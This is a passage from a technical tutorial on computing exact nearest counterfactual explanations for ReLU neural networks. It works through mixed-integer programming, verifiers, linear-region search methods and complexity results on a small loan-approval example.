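y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. In both cases, the remaining inequality holds automatically as long as l and u are correct. The encoding is therefore exact, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves. The paper's software is called MIPVerify.

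Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write the same thing differently. They split z into y − s, with y and s both non-negative, and use the 0/1 variable to force one of them to zero. (Their variable is 1 when the unit is off, which is worth knowing before copying constraints from one paper into the other's code.)

The type of optimisation problem depends on which distance is used. For L1, each feature gets an extra variable that must be at least as large as the absolute change in that feature, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. For L-infinity, the solver minimises a single extra variable that must be at least as large as every absolute change. Both objectives are linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. For L2, the solver minimises the sum of the squared changes, which makes the problem a mixed-integer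 quadratic program. The solver's tolerance then applies to the squared distance, so a gap of 1 per cent there is a gap of about half a per cent in the distance.

The constraints in C are easy to add. Holding age fixed takes one equation, and a feature with five categories becomes five 0/1 variables that add up to 1.

### Branch and bound on the loan example

Solvers handle 0/1 variables by branch and bound. The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting problem, called a relaxation, is easier to solve and still allows every solution of the original, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches, with the variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It relaxes and splits each branch in the same way. It drops a branch that has no solution or whose lower bound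 is at least the distance of the best counterfactual found so far.

In the loan example, only the second unit has an a. When a can be fractional, the four inequalities allow y to be as large as

u(z − l) / (u − l) = 0.25(x2 + 1)

With y at this maximum, the requirement f ≥ 0 becomes 0.5 x1 + 0.75 x2 ≥ 0.25. The nearest point that satisfies it is (0.154, 0.231), at a distance of 0.25 / √0.8125 ≈ 0.277, with a ≈ 0.615. The real network outputs −0.92 at this point, so the point is not a counterfactual and 0.277 is only a lower bound on the exact distance.

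Next the solver splits on a. With a = 0, the second unit contributes nothing and approval requires x1 ≥ 2, which is outside the box, so this branch has no solution. With a = 1, y equals x2 − 0.5 and the nearest approved point is (0.135, 0.811), at a distance of 0.822. That point is a valid counterfactual, and no remaining branch could contain a closer one. The solver therefore certifies 0.822 after one split, whereas the hand calculation went through four regions.

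### Why loose bounds make the solver slow

Suppose the bounds on the second unit were −3 and 1, twice as wide as before. They would still be correct, and the exact distance would be the same. But the relaxation would let the unit output 0.625 at the applicant's own position, where z is −0.5. The network's relaxed output there would be 0.875, which counts as approval, so the lower bound on the distance would be 0.

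Here that adds no work, because one split is enough to solve the problem anyway. In a larger network with loose bounds, the solver may have to fix dozens of units before the lower bound rises enough to drop a branch, and each additional level of splitting can double the number of branches. Tighter bounds let the solver drop branches sooner. For example, the closest counterfactual in L1, found earlier at (0, 0.833), is at L2 distance 0.833. Using it to shrink the box narrows the second unit's bounds to −1.333 and 0.333, which raises the relaxation's lower bound from 0.277 to 0.640.

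Interval arithmetic is the way to get bounds that takes the least computation. For the upper bound on z, it takes the largest possible value of each incoming quantity with a positive weight and the smallest possible value of each one with a negative weight, and adds the constant. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. It makes these choices separately for each unit, so they can contradict one another. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 2. The quantity x1 + x2 has bounds of −2 and 4, and −x1 − x2 has bounds of −4 and 2. Interval arithmetic puts their sum between −6 and 6, although it is always 0.

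A tighter method maximises and minimises z for each unit over a relaxation of all earlier layers, which takes two linear programs per unit. Fischetti and Jo instead solved two full MIPs per unit, with a limit of five minutes for each. They tested the effect on small classifiers of handwritten digits by searching for the smallest L1 change that would make the network choose a particular wrong digit by a margin of at least 20 per cent over any other. They did 100 runs per network, with a limit of 300 seconds for each run.

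| Units in hidden layers | Solved with the solver's own bounds | Solved with tightened bounds | Mean time, own bounds | Mean time, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

The times exclude tightening the bounds, which is needed only once per network because the bounds hold for every possible image. But they are looser than bounds computed for the neighbourhood of one image. Tjeng and colleagues instead compute new bounds for each input, over only the permitted changes to that input. To save time, they start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for units whose sign is still undecided.

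Removing these choices one at a time showed how much each contributed. The test network had 4,804 units, and the solver had to determine whether any change of at most 0.1 per pixel could alter the decision. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Going straight to linear programs raised this to 7.8 seconds, and computing the bounds over all images raised it to 58 seconds. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, raised it to 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the bounds. Several earlier encodings had used such symmetric bounds.

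The bounds are also why a solver can handle a network of that size. On average, only 121 of its 4,804 units could switch within the permitted changes. A second network with the same architecture but different training had 546 switchable units and took 136 seconds. A network with 500 units, 298 of them switchable, took 312 seconds. The number of switchable units predicts solving time better than network size does, but not very reliably. The largest network had 107,496 units, about 1,900 of them switchable, and took 15 seconds.

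That last figure has made exact methods look more scalable than they are for distances. It comes from a yes/no question about a very small radius, 8/255 of the pixel range, on a network trained to resist small changes. For networks without such training, Tjeng and colleagues report exact minimal distances only for digit classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. They also computed minimal distances for digit classifiers with 4,804 units, but those networks had the training, and the distances cover only images whose label could be flipped by a change within the tested radius. A search for the closest counterfactual has to cover at least the minimal distance, and in an ordinary network many more units can switch on or off over that range.

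### Stronger formulations and faster solvers

The four inequalities are the best possible if nothing is known about z except its bounds. But z is a weighted sum of quantities that have their own bounds, and Tjeng and colleagues note that further inequalities can use those bounds. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its z lies between −1 and 1, so the relaxation allows an output y of up to (x1 + x2)/2. At (1, 0) that limit is 0.5, although the unit's actual output is 0. The inequalities y ≤ x1 and y ≤ x2 always hold for this unit, and adding them forces the relaxed output at (1, 0) to be 0. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a solver would add only those that the current relaxed solution violates.

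Pal and colleagues (2026) cite work on stronger formulations by Tsay and colleagues (2021) and Huchette and colleagues (2026), but still find that exact certification takes a lot of computation for larger networks. In their experiments on networks 64 units wide and 2 to 32 layers deep, an exact solver with a time limit certified the optimum in 3,448 cases. They also point out that a solver may find a good counterfactual early and then spend most of its time proving that no closer one exists.

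Solve time also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.5 seconds on the 4,804-unit network with the commercial solver Gurobi. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds, and GLPK timed out on almost 4 per cent of the images.

Setting a network's smallest weights to zero can also make the distance faster to compute. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in the first layer of the 500-unit network and the smallest 25 per cent in the second. The error rate on test images rose from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent, and the mean solve time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. The computed distances apply to the pruned network, so this helps only if people will use that network.

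### Bisection with a verifier

The other way to find the exact distance is to use a verifier, a program that decides whether any input in a given set makes the network behave in a given way. If the verifier can decide whether there is a counterfactual within radius r, we can approach the minimal distance by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii.

For the L-infinity distance in the loan example, the search can start between 0 and 1. The solver finds no counterfactual within 0.5, so the range becomes 0.5 to 1. It then finds one within 0.75, none within 0.625 or 0.6875, and one within 0.71875. After these five questions, the minimal distance must lie between 0.6875 and 0.71875, and the true value is 0.714. Questions about small radii are easy to answer; for example, neither unit can switch within 0.5 of the applicant, so the first question requires no splitting.

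*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early verifier for this purpose. It is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about, say, real numbers can be true. A simple SMT encoding treats each unit as an either/or, so the solver may try all 2ⁿ combinations for n units. Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts from values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, z and y, and lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, z). It repairs these violations along with the others, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to, which for many units is never. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 networks, each with 300 units, from a prototype collision-avoidance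 system for unmanned aircraft.

Earlier work had found general-purpose SMT and MIP encodings practical only for very small networks. But the speed of MIP depends heavily on how tightly the input to each ReLU is bounded. With tight bounds, Tjeng and colleagues found minimal L-infinity distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning Reluplex, but different hardware is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

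*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced bisection to counterfactual explanations. Its method, MACE, translates the classifier, the distance and the constraints into one formula and passes it to an off-the-shelf SMT solver, Z3. It works for decision trees and random forests as well as for networks. Distances are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the search stops when the range of possible minimum distances is no wider than a tolerance ε. That takes 10 solver calls for ε = 0.001 and 17 for ε = 0.00001. MACE returns a counterfactual at most ε further away than the closest one, together with a lower bound on the minimum distance.

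Extra precision therefore requires few extra questions to the solver, and it can matter a great deal when the true distance is small, because ε is an absolute amount. Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with picking the nearest person in the dataset who had received the other decision. For a network with two hidden layers of 10 units, trained on credit data, MACE's L1 distances averaged 15 per cent of the distance to that person with ε = 0.001, and 4 per cent with ε = 0.00001. Many of the true distances must have been of the order of 0.001 or less, so a guarantee of "within 0.001" allowed answers several times too far away. Dividing the final upper bound by the final lower bound gives a relative guarantee.

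### What Scaling Guarantees guarantees

MACE had trouble even with networks of this size. According to *Scaling Guarantees*, the SMT solver might never finish on a network with 20 units. The paper's method, which has two main versions, replaces most or all of the SMT solving with MIPs.

MIP-EXP keeps the yes/no questions. It starts with a radius of ε and doubles it until a counterfactual turns up, and then bisects the last interval. For each question it recomputes the bounds on all the units within the current interval. It then maximises the network's output (for a refused applicant) and stops as soon as the output reaches the threshold. When the doubling ends, no counterfactual lies within half the current radius, so the one just found is already at most twice as far away as the closest. MIP-OBJ makes the distance the objective and solves a single MIP, as in the seven steps above. It computes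 the bounds only once, over the full range of distances from 0 to 1, which makes them looser. (A third version, MIP-SAT, uses the bounds to remove units that cannot switch from MACE's formula and leaves the rest to Z3.)

The main tests used networks with two hidden layers of 10 units on three datasets: Adult (income, 51 inputs), Credit (loan default, 20 inputs) and COMPAS (reoffending, 7 inputs). Each test covered 500 people, and both MIP versions found a counterfactual for all of them. They were much faster than MACE, and in the L1 comparison also faster than DiCE, a gradient-based search with no guarantee. The paper plots the running times but doesn't tabulate them, and the plots leave out every person for whom any method failed to finish, which probably makes the slower methods look faster than they are. Further tests used wider and deeper networks, with up to about 18,000 parameters by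 Pal and colleagues' count. On the larger Credit and Adult networks, DiCE scaled better than the MIPs, but its counterfactuals were much further away.

MIP-EXP and MIP-OBJ both guarantee a distance within ε of the minimum, provided that the run finishes and the arithmetic is accurate. MIP-EXP bisects until the remaining range is within ε, and MIP-OBJ runs until the gap between its upper and lower bounds is at most ε. The framework approximates the ReLU units only to compute l and u, and the MIP that searches for the counterfactual encodes them exactly. In their paper on *PICE*, a later method that works through the linear regions, Villani, Albini and colleagues say in passing that this framework does not guarantee minimality. They give no argument, and the formulation does not support the claim.

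If Villani and colleagues meant that the distance is not exactly minimal, they are right, but the same is true of any result from a numerical solver. A fairer complaint is that the paper never states the value of ε. Its L1 distance is an average over the features, each scaled by its range, so with 20 features, an ε of 0.001 would allow one feature to move 2 per cent of its range unnecessarily.

The proviso about arithmetic also matters in practice. Across COMPAS networks of increasing depth, MIP-OBJ found a counterfactual for an average of 99.1 per cent of people and MIP-EXP for 93.7 per cent, when both should have reached 100. *Scaling Guarantees* attributes the shortfall to numerical instability in the solver, which also made some distances too large.

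### How an exact result can be wrong

The most common mistake is to record a run that hit its time limit as an optimum. The solver returns the best counterfactual it has found, which is valid, but its distance is only an upper bound on the minimum. The solver's status code and the gap between its bounds identify such runs, but both are lost if the program saves only the distance. Many running times at or near the limit are another sign. An average gap can also mislead because it combines finished and unfinished runs. For Fischetti and Jo's 70-unit network, the average gap with tightened bounds was 11.4 per cent, but two thirds of the runs had finished with no gap, so the rest must have averaged about 35 per cent.

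Numerical tolerance causes a different problem. By default, Gurobi accepts 0.00001 as 0. If the second unit in the loan example had a loose upper bound of u = 50,000, the inequality y ≤ u·a would let the unit output 0.5 when it should be off. That is enough to approve the applicant without any change, so the solver would report a certified distance of 0. Running the returned input through the real network reveals the error, because the output is −1. Tight bounds make such errors much smaller, and a margin μ compensates for the rest.

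If the returned point fails only narrowly, it may be possible to repair it by setting every a to exactly 0 or 1, whichever the solver chose, and solving again. This leaves an easy problem over a single linear region. *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) classifies that problem as a linear program for L1 and L-infinity and a convex quadratic program for L2. The repair usually gives a valid counterfactual, but it does not improve the lower bound, which still depends on the original run.

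Bounds that exclude the true answer are the most dangerous fault, because the solver's output looks correct. Suppose the upper bound on the second unit were mistakenly set to 0.2 instead of 0.5. The encoding would forbid savings above 0.7. The solver would return the point (0.8, 0.7) with no gap, and the real network would approve it, but its distance is 1.063 and the true minimum is 0.822. With an upper bound of 0.1, the solver would report that no counterfactual exists in the box.

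Such bounds can easily arise in at least two ways. One is to stop a unit's own MIP early and use the largest z found so far. The solver's upper bound on z is safe to use instead, because it is valid whenever the run stops. The other is to pass bounds on z to the next layer without first applying the ReLU. A unit with z between −3 and −1 always outputs 0, so the next layer should receive bounds of 0 and 0. *Scaling Guarantees* includes this step, but Tsiourvas and colleagues omit it from their printed formula, so anyone using that formula needs to add it.

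Fischetti and Jo observe that if the input is fixed, every other variable in a correct encoding has to take the value that the network computes, so the program always has a solution. (The 0/1 variable of a unit with z exactly 0 can take either value.) Fixing the input to each of a few thousand points from the box, and checking that the program stays feasible and gives the same output as the network, is therefore a useful test of the encoding. In the example with the bound of 0.2, the known counterfactual (0, 1) would fail because its z is 0.5, which is above the bound. Passing the test doesn't prove that the bounds are right. Points found by a fast search are especially useful, since a valid counterfactual closer than the "certified" distance shows that something is wrong.

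A single false "no" can do similar damage in a bisection. If the verifier had wrongly reported that the loan example has no counterfactual within an L-infinity distance of 0.75, the search would have continued between 0.75 and 1 and settled just above 0.75, with a narrow final range and a valid counterfactual. If the later queries only require a counterfactual within the outer radius, the verifier may still return one closer than 0.75, which would contradict its earlier answer. MIP-EXP also requires the counterfactual to lie beyond the inner radius, so its later queries cannot reveal the error. *Scaling Guarantees* recommends running both MIP versions and comparing their answers, which would catch many of these errors, but not one caused by a faulty bound that both versions share.

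## Computing the exact distance region by region

Searching the linear regions directly requires no bounds on the units, so it can check a MIP's answer even if the MIP used a faulty bound. Each region requires solving only a small convex problem, so the running time depends mainly on how many regions are visited, which is also the main difference between the methods below.

### Listing every region

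PICE, the method of Villani and colleagues, visits them all:

1. List every activation pattern that some input produces.
2. Cut each region along the decision boundary, so that each piece has a single decision.
3. Discard the pieces that have the applicant's own decision.
4. Find the nearest remaining piece and the nearest point in it.

In the first step, solving a linear program shows whether any input satisfies all of a pattern's inequalities. Testing all 2ⁿ patterns would take too long, so PICE builds them up one unit at a time and tests each partial pattern. If the inequalities for three units contradict each other, adding more inequalities cannot remove the contradiction, so PICE drops every pattern that extends that partial pattern.

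All four patterns of the two-unit loan network occur, so none can be dropped. Suppose the network had a third unit with z = x1 + 2. Whenever the first unit is on, x1 is above −1, so the third unit must also be on. The partial pattern "first on, third off" therefore fails its test, which removes two of the eight patterns. In a network with 21 units, one contradiction among three units removes 2¹⁸ patterns, or 262,144.

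PICE runs this search on each layer separately, treating the previous layer's outputs as if they could take any values. It then uses more linear programs to check which combinations of layer patterns an actual input can produce. The separate searches save little when layers are narrow. Villani and colleagues tested PICE on networks with three layers of seven units, and seven hyperplanes in seven or more dimensions normally produce all 128 possible patterns, so nearly all the elimination must come from the check between layers. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that instead goes through the layers in order. It cuts each region formed by the earlier layers with the next layer's hyperplanes and discards empty pieces immediately.

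In the loan example, the second step splits three of the four regions into an approved piece and a refused piece. It does not split the fourth, where both units are off. The three approved pieces are at L2 distances of 0.822, 1.414 and 2, as in the hand calculation, and PICE returns the closest point, at 0.822.

This is the global minimum because every counterfactual lies in one of the approved pieces, and PICE has found the nearest point in the nearest piece. Villani and colleagues prove this for L2 distance, assuming that the list of regions is complete. But a linear programming solver works to a tolerance and may classify a very thin region as empty. If the closest counterfactual were in that region, PICE would return too large a distance without warning.

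Listing the regions is slow even for small networks. With 21 units, PICE averaged 64 seconds per counterfactual on the Adult income data and 42 seconds on data from the lender Lending Club. But the list does not depend on the applicant, so a bank could compute and store it once, then repeat only the last step for each new application.

Villani and colleagues also have a faster variant that skips the list. It draws random points around the applicant, runs the network on each to find its pattern, and searches only the regions that contain those points. The result is a valid counterfactual, but a closer one may lie in a region with no sampled points, so the distance found is only an upper bound.

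They prove a lower bound on the probability that uniform samples from a large box hit every region. But the bound depends on the volume of the smallest region, which can't be known without listing the regions. Volumes also shrink quickly as features are added. A region that spans half the range of each of 20 features fills about a millionth of the box, and hitting it with 95 per cent probability takes about three million samples. On the Adult data the variant took 0.7 seconds, but its counterfactuals were on average eight times as far away as PICE's.

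### Searching outward from the applicant

PICE does as much work on distant regions as on nearby ones. GeoCert, the algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), avoids this by starting in the applicant's own region and working outward. It keeps a queue of faces (the flat sides where regions meet) and pieces of the decision boundary, ordered by distance from the applicant. At each step, it removes the nearest item. If that item is a face, GeoCert crosses it and adds the faces and boundary pieces of the region on the other side. The search ends when the nearest item is a piece of the decision boundary.

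In the loan example, the search takes two steps:

| Region entered (first unit, second unit) | Items added, with L2 distances | Nearest item in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| on, off | face x2 = 0.5 at 0.5; face x1 = −1 at 1; decision boundary at 2 | face at 0.5 |
| on, on | decision boundary at 0.822; face x1 = −1 at 1.118 | decision boundary at 0.822 |

GeoCert stops there and returns 0.822, having visited two of the four regions. It finds the boundary piece at distance 2 earlier, but continues because the queue still contains nearer items.

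A proof by contradiction shows that GeoCert returns the closest boundary point. If another boundary point were closer to the applicant, every point on the straight line from the applicant to it would also be closer than the returned point. If that line stayed inside regions already visited, the closer boundary piece would be in the queue. If it left them, it would cross a face in the queue. Either way, the queue would have contained an item nearer than the one GeoCert removed, which is impossible because GeoCert always removes the nearest item first.

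The argument relies on neighbouring regions sharing a whole face, which Jordan and colleagues prove is always true for ReLU networks. Crossing that face normally switches exactly one unit, so GeoCert can write down the next region's activation pattern immediately. Jordan and colleagues also show that when polyhedra overlap arbitrarily, the number of flat pieces in the outer boundary of k of them in n dimensions can grow like kⁿ⁻¹, which is too many to search.

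A region can have as many faces as the network has units, and computing the exact distance to each face requires solving a convex program. A known counterfactual makes most of these programs unnecessary. The formula for a flat boundary gives the distance to the hyperplane that contains a face, and the face is at least that far away. If the hyperplane is at least as far away as the known counterfactual, GeoCert can ignore the face. In the example, the counterfactual at (0, 1) is at distance 1, so of the faces of the applicant's region, GeoCert needs to keep only the one at 0.5.

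Jordan and colleagues also propose ordering the queue by each face's distance plus a lower bound on the further distance needed to reach the threshold. This bound is the output's remaining shortfall divided by an upper bound on the network's steepest slope. In the loan example that slope is 3.041. The output is −1.5 everywhere on the face at x1 = −1, so the face's value in the queue rises from 1 to 1 + 1.5/3.041 = 1.493. The value for the face at x2 = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.822, which equals the minimal distance because the output climbs at the steepest slope beyond that face. The answer is still exact, and the search needs to visit fewer regions. In larger networks the available bounds on the slope are usually much too high, so they change the order less.

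Jordan and colleagues timed GeoCert against a MIP on two networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in images of 784 pixels. The figures are averages over 128 images:

| Units in hidden layers | Distance used | Minimal distance | GeoCert | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | L-infinity | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 20, 20 | L-infinity | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 10, 50, 10 | L2 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
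| 20, 20 | L2 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The two methods agree on the average distance to three decimal places in every row, which is good evidence that both implementations are correct. The MIP was faster each time. GeoCert took three to five times as long on the network with fewer units, so a network's size is a poor guide to how many regions lie between an input and the boundary. When GeoCert processes items in order of plain distance, it has to visit every region that is closer to the input than the boundary is. Its advantage over a MIP is that the distance of the item it has just removed is always a proven lower bound, so a run stopped early still gives a useful result.

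Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the computation with an algorithm called LayerCert. The first layer's units divide the input space into large regions, and each later layer subdivides them. GeoCert doesn't use this nesting, and measures the distance to every face of every small region with the inequalities from all layers. LayerCert moves between large regions using only the first layer's inequalities, and examines subdivisions only within the large regions it reaches. Lim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LayerCert solves fewer and smaller convex programs than GeoCert. LayerCert can also compute a quick bound for a large region and skip all its subdivisions if the bound rules out a decision boundary there.

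In the experiments, LayerCert consistently beat GeoCert with the plain distance order, and its versions with quick bounds also beat GeoCert with the slope-based order in most cases. The experiments did not compare LayerCert with a MIP. GeoCert had been slower than a MIP, so it remains unclear whether LayerCert or a MIP is faster for exact distances.

### Searching only the regions that contain data

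Most regions contain no real person's data, and Tsiourvas and colleagues search only "live" regions, which contain at least one data point that the network already places in the wanted class. There are at most as many live regions as such points, so 5,000 approved applicants lead to at most 5,000 small problems, however many regions the network has. Live regions are also easy to find, because running the network on each approved applicant gives the activation pattern of that applicant's region.

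The answer is then the closest counterfactual in any live region, which may not be the closest overall. Suppose that the only approved applicants on file in the loan example are at (2.5, 0) and (3, 0.2). Both are in the region where only the first unit is on, so the search returns (2, 0) at distance 2, more than twice the true minimum. If the file also contains an approved applicant at (0.5, 1.2), the region where both units are on becomes live and the search finds the point at 0.822. In both cases the result is a valid upper bound and is no further away than the nearest approved applicant on file, provided that this person meets the constraints in C. It gives no lower bound. (Some users may prefer such an answer anyway, because a region that contains real people is more likely to give a realistic counterfactual.)

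Villani and colleagues call a similar variant of PICE "plausible". It searches only the regions that contain some minimum number of data points, whatever their class. It could search the region where both units are on even if the only person there were a refused applicant at (0, 0.6). On the Adult and Lending Club data, this variant took about half a second, while full PICE took 64 and 42 seconds, and the average distances matched to all four digits printed. The closest counterfactual was apparently almost always in a region with data, but these networks had only 21 units, and larger networks divide the same data among many more regions.

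To save more time, Tsiourvas and colleagues sort the approved data points by distance from the applicant and search only the m nearest live regions. With m = 5 on the Adult data, this took an average of 0.7, 5.7 and 14.9 seconds for six-layer networks with 50, 100 and 200 units per hidden layer. A MIP for the whole network reached its 60-second limit at all three sizes. They report optimality gaps of at most 2 per cent for the restricted search and conclude that its solutions are near-optimal. But with the activation pattern fixed, the solver can bound the distance only within the region it is searching, so a small gap does not rule out a closer counterfactual in another region.

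They also state a theorem that the probability of missing the best live region falls exponentially as m grows. The proof assumes that the distance saved by moving from the data point to the best point in its region is independent from one region to the next. Even under that assumption, the bound fails in a simple case. If six live regions have data points equally far from the applicant, and the savings are independent with the same continuous distribution, then by symmetry each region is equally likely to hold the closest counterfactual. Searching five of them therefore misses it with probability 1/6, about 0.167, but the formula in the proof gives at most e^(−5/2), about 0.082. The error is that the proof multiplies the probabilities of events that are not independent, because they all involve the same unsearched region.

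The experiments are better support for a small m. The average distance over 20 applicants mostly stopped improving at m = 5, with a few small improvements at 10 or 20. But the experiments went no higher than m = 20 and did not include a search of all live regions for comparison.

### How many regions there can be

With one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane. The number of regions that n hyperplanes can create in d dimensions is at most

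C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For 50 units and two inputs this is 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276, a tiny fraction of the 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns. With 10 inputs the maximum is about 13.4 billion, and with 50 inputs all 2⁵⁰ patterns can occur.

For a fixed number of inputs, the sum grows like nᵈ. Every further hidden layer can cut each existing region into about nᵈ pieces again. A network with l layers, counting the output layer, has l − 1 hidden layers and therefore at most on the order of

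n^((l − 1)d)

regions, where n is now the number of units in the widest hidden layer. Two hidden layers of 50 units on two inputs allow at most 1,276² regions, about 1.6 million, which a computer can go through. Froese and colleagues prove that their layer-by-layer algorithm lists the regions in this much time, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the network's description. They use the list to find the network's largest output. Solving the distance problem in each region instead gives the closest counterfactual at about the same cost.

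Tsiourvas and colleagues quote a sharper formula that accounts for units that are off, which pass nothing on. When many units in a layer are off, the next layer's inputs vary in fewer dimensions, so its hyperplanes divide them into fewer regions. For the networks on which Villani and colleagues tested PICE, the formula gives at most 746,554 regions, about a third of the 2,097,152 patterns.

In these formulas, only the features that can change count as dimensions. If an application has 20 features but the constraints fix 17 of them, the search is three-dimensional, and one hidden layer of 50 units creates at most 20,876 regions. PICE's "sparse" variant uses this by building a smaller network that takes only the chosen features as inputs and agrees with the original network when the other features keep their fixed values. On the Lending Club data, it reduced the average time from 14 to 9 seconds.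 But the network makes the same decision throughout some of these smaller spaces, and the variant found no valid counterfactual for 13 per cent of applicants.

All these figures are maxima, and Villani and colleagues cite experiments by Hanin and Rolnick (2019) in which real networks had far fewer regions. Lim and colleagues cite an upper bound from the same work on the expected number of regions, but it is still exponential in the number of inputs or the number of units, whichever is smaller.

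### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the list

For any fixed number of inputs and layers, n^((l − 1)d) is a polynomial in n, so listing the regions counts as fast in the sense used earlier. But d is in the exponent, so with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each additional input can multiply the running time by 1,000. It would be much better if this factor did not depend on the size of the network.

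Some problems about ReLU networks do allow this, such as deciding whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm for this problem whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a fixed polynomial in the network's size. Going from five input dimensions to six multiplies the first factor by about 15, whether the network has 50 units or 50,000. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable, and here the parameter is d.

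Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard, even with a single hidden layer. The problem therefore almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm, because one would yield fixed-parameter algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found any. A well-known example is finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other, where the running time of every known algorithm has an exponent that grows with k.

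Their proof encodes a version of that problem in which each node has one of k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The network has one input per colour. Each node gets its own whole number, such that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For example, if two red nodes are 1 and 2, and two blue nodes are 4 and 8, the red-blue sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10.

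For every colour, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each node of that colour. For every pair of colours, it adds a ridge of height 1 wherever the two inputs add up to the sum for a connected pair. If red node 2 is connected to blue node 8, there is a ridge where the red and blue inputs add up to 10, and no other red-blue pair can produce that sum. With three colours, the total reaches 3 + 3 = 6 if a suitable choice of nodes exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise. The network then subtracts 5, so its output is positive somewhere exactly when such a choice exists.

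This is stronger than the usual proofs of NP-hardness because the number of inputs equals the number of colours, however many nodes the graph has. A method that was fast for few inputs would therefore find small connected groups quickly even in huge graphs. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is essentially optimal up to the constant of proportionality, which the theorem does not fix. An algorithm that took n^(d/2) steps instead of nᵈ would be consistent with the theorem, and for 1,000 units and four inputs it would reduce 10¹² steps to a million.

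Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. One input can encode several choices as the digits of a large number, and each additional layer can read one digit.

These theorems are about whether the output is ever positive, but the first extends easily to distance, although Froese and colleagues do not state this result. If we subtract 5.5 instead of 5 in the three-colour example, the output is at least 0 somewhere when a suitable choice of nodes exists and at most −0.5 everywhere when none does. We place the applicant at the origin. All the node numbers are at least 1, so no spike or ridge reaches the origin and the applicant is refused. If a suitable choice exists, the corresponding node numbers give a counterfactual, and each is at most about the cube of the number of nodes. If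 none exists, there is no counterfactual at any distance. An algorithm for the minimal distance would therefore solve the graph problem, so its exponent must also grow in proportion to d.

The same holds when a counterfactual is already known. Adding the extra input t from the 3-SAT construction, with its large constant M, guarantees a counterfactual and makes the minimal distance either moderate or enormous, depending on the graph. Since M can be exponentially large, even approximating the distance within an exponential factor requires a running time whose exponent grows with the number of inputs.

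## Bracketing the distance when the solver does not finish

When a MIP hits its time limit, or a network has too many linear regions to search, we can still bound the minimal distance from above and below. A fast search will usually find a counterfactual, whose distance is an upper bound, and there are several ways to prove a lower bound. If the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 1.3, the counterfactual is at most 1.3 times as far away as the closest one. The set-cover theorem and related results rule out a fast algorithm that guarantees a small ratio on every network, but the ratio for a particular input may still be small.

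The upper bound is valid only if its counterfactual satisfies the constraints in C. A lower bound computed without them is still valid, because constraints can only remove counterfactuals and so cannot reduce the minimal distance.

### Lower bounds from the steepest slope

The quickest lower bound comes from the network's steepest slope, which earlier limited how far away a careless choice of counterfactual could be. This slope is called the network's Lipschitz constant, L (K in the earlier formula), and the bound is

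minimal distance ≥ |f(x0)| / L

A required margin μ adds to the numerator of the lower bound, and L is the largest dual norm of the gradient in any linear region. In the two-unit loan network, L is 3.041 under L2, so the distance is at least 1 / 3.041 ≈ 0.329. If the only known counterfactual is (2, 0), the bracket runs from 0.329 to 2, a ratio of 6.1. Both bounds are loose, since the true distance of 0.822 is 2.5 times the lower bound and the upper bound is 2.4 times the true distance.

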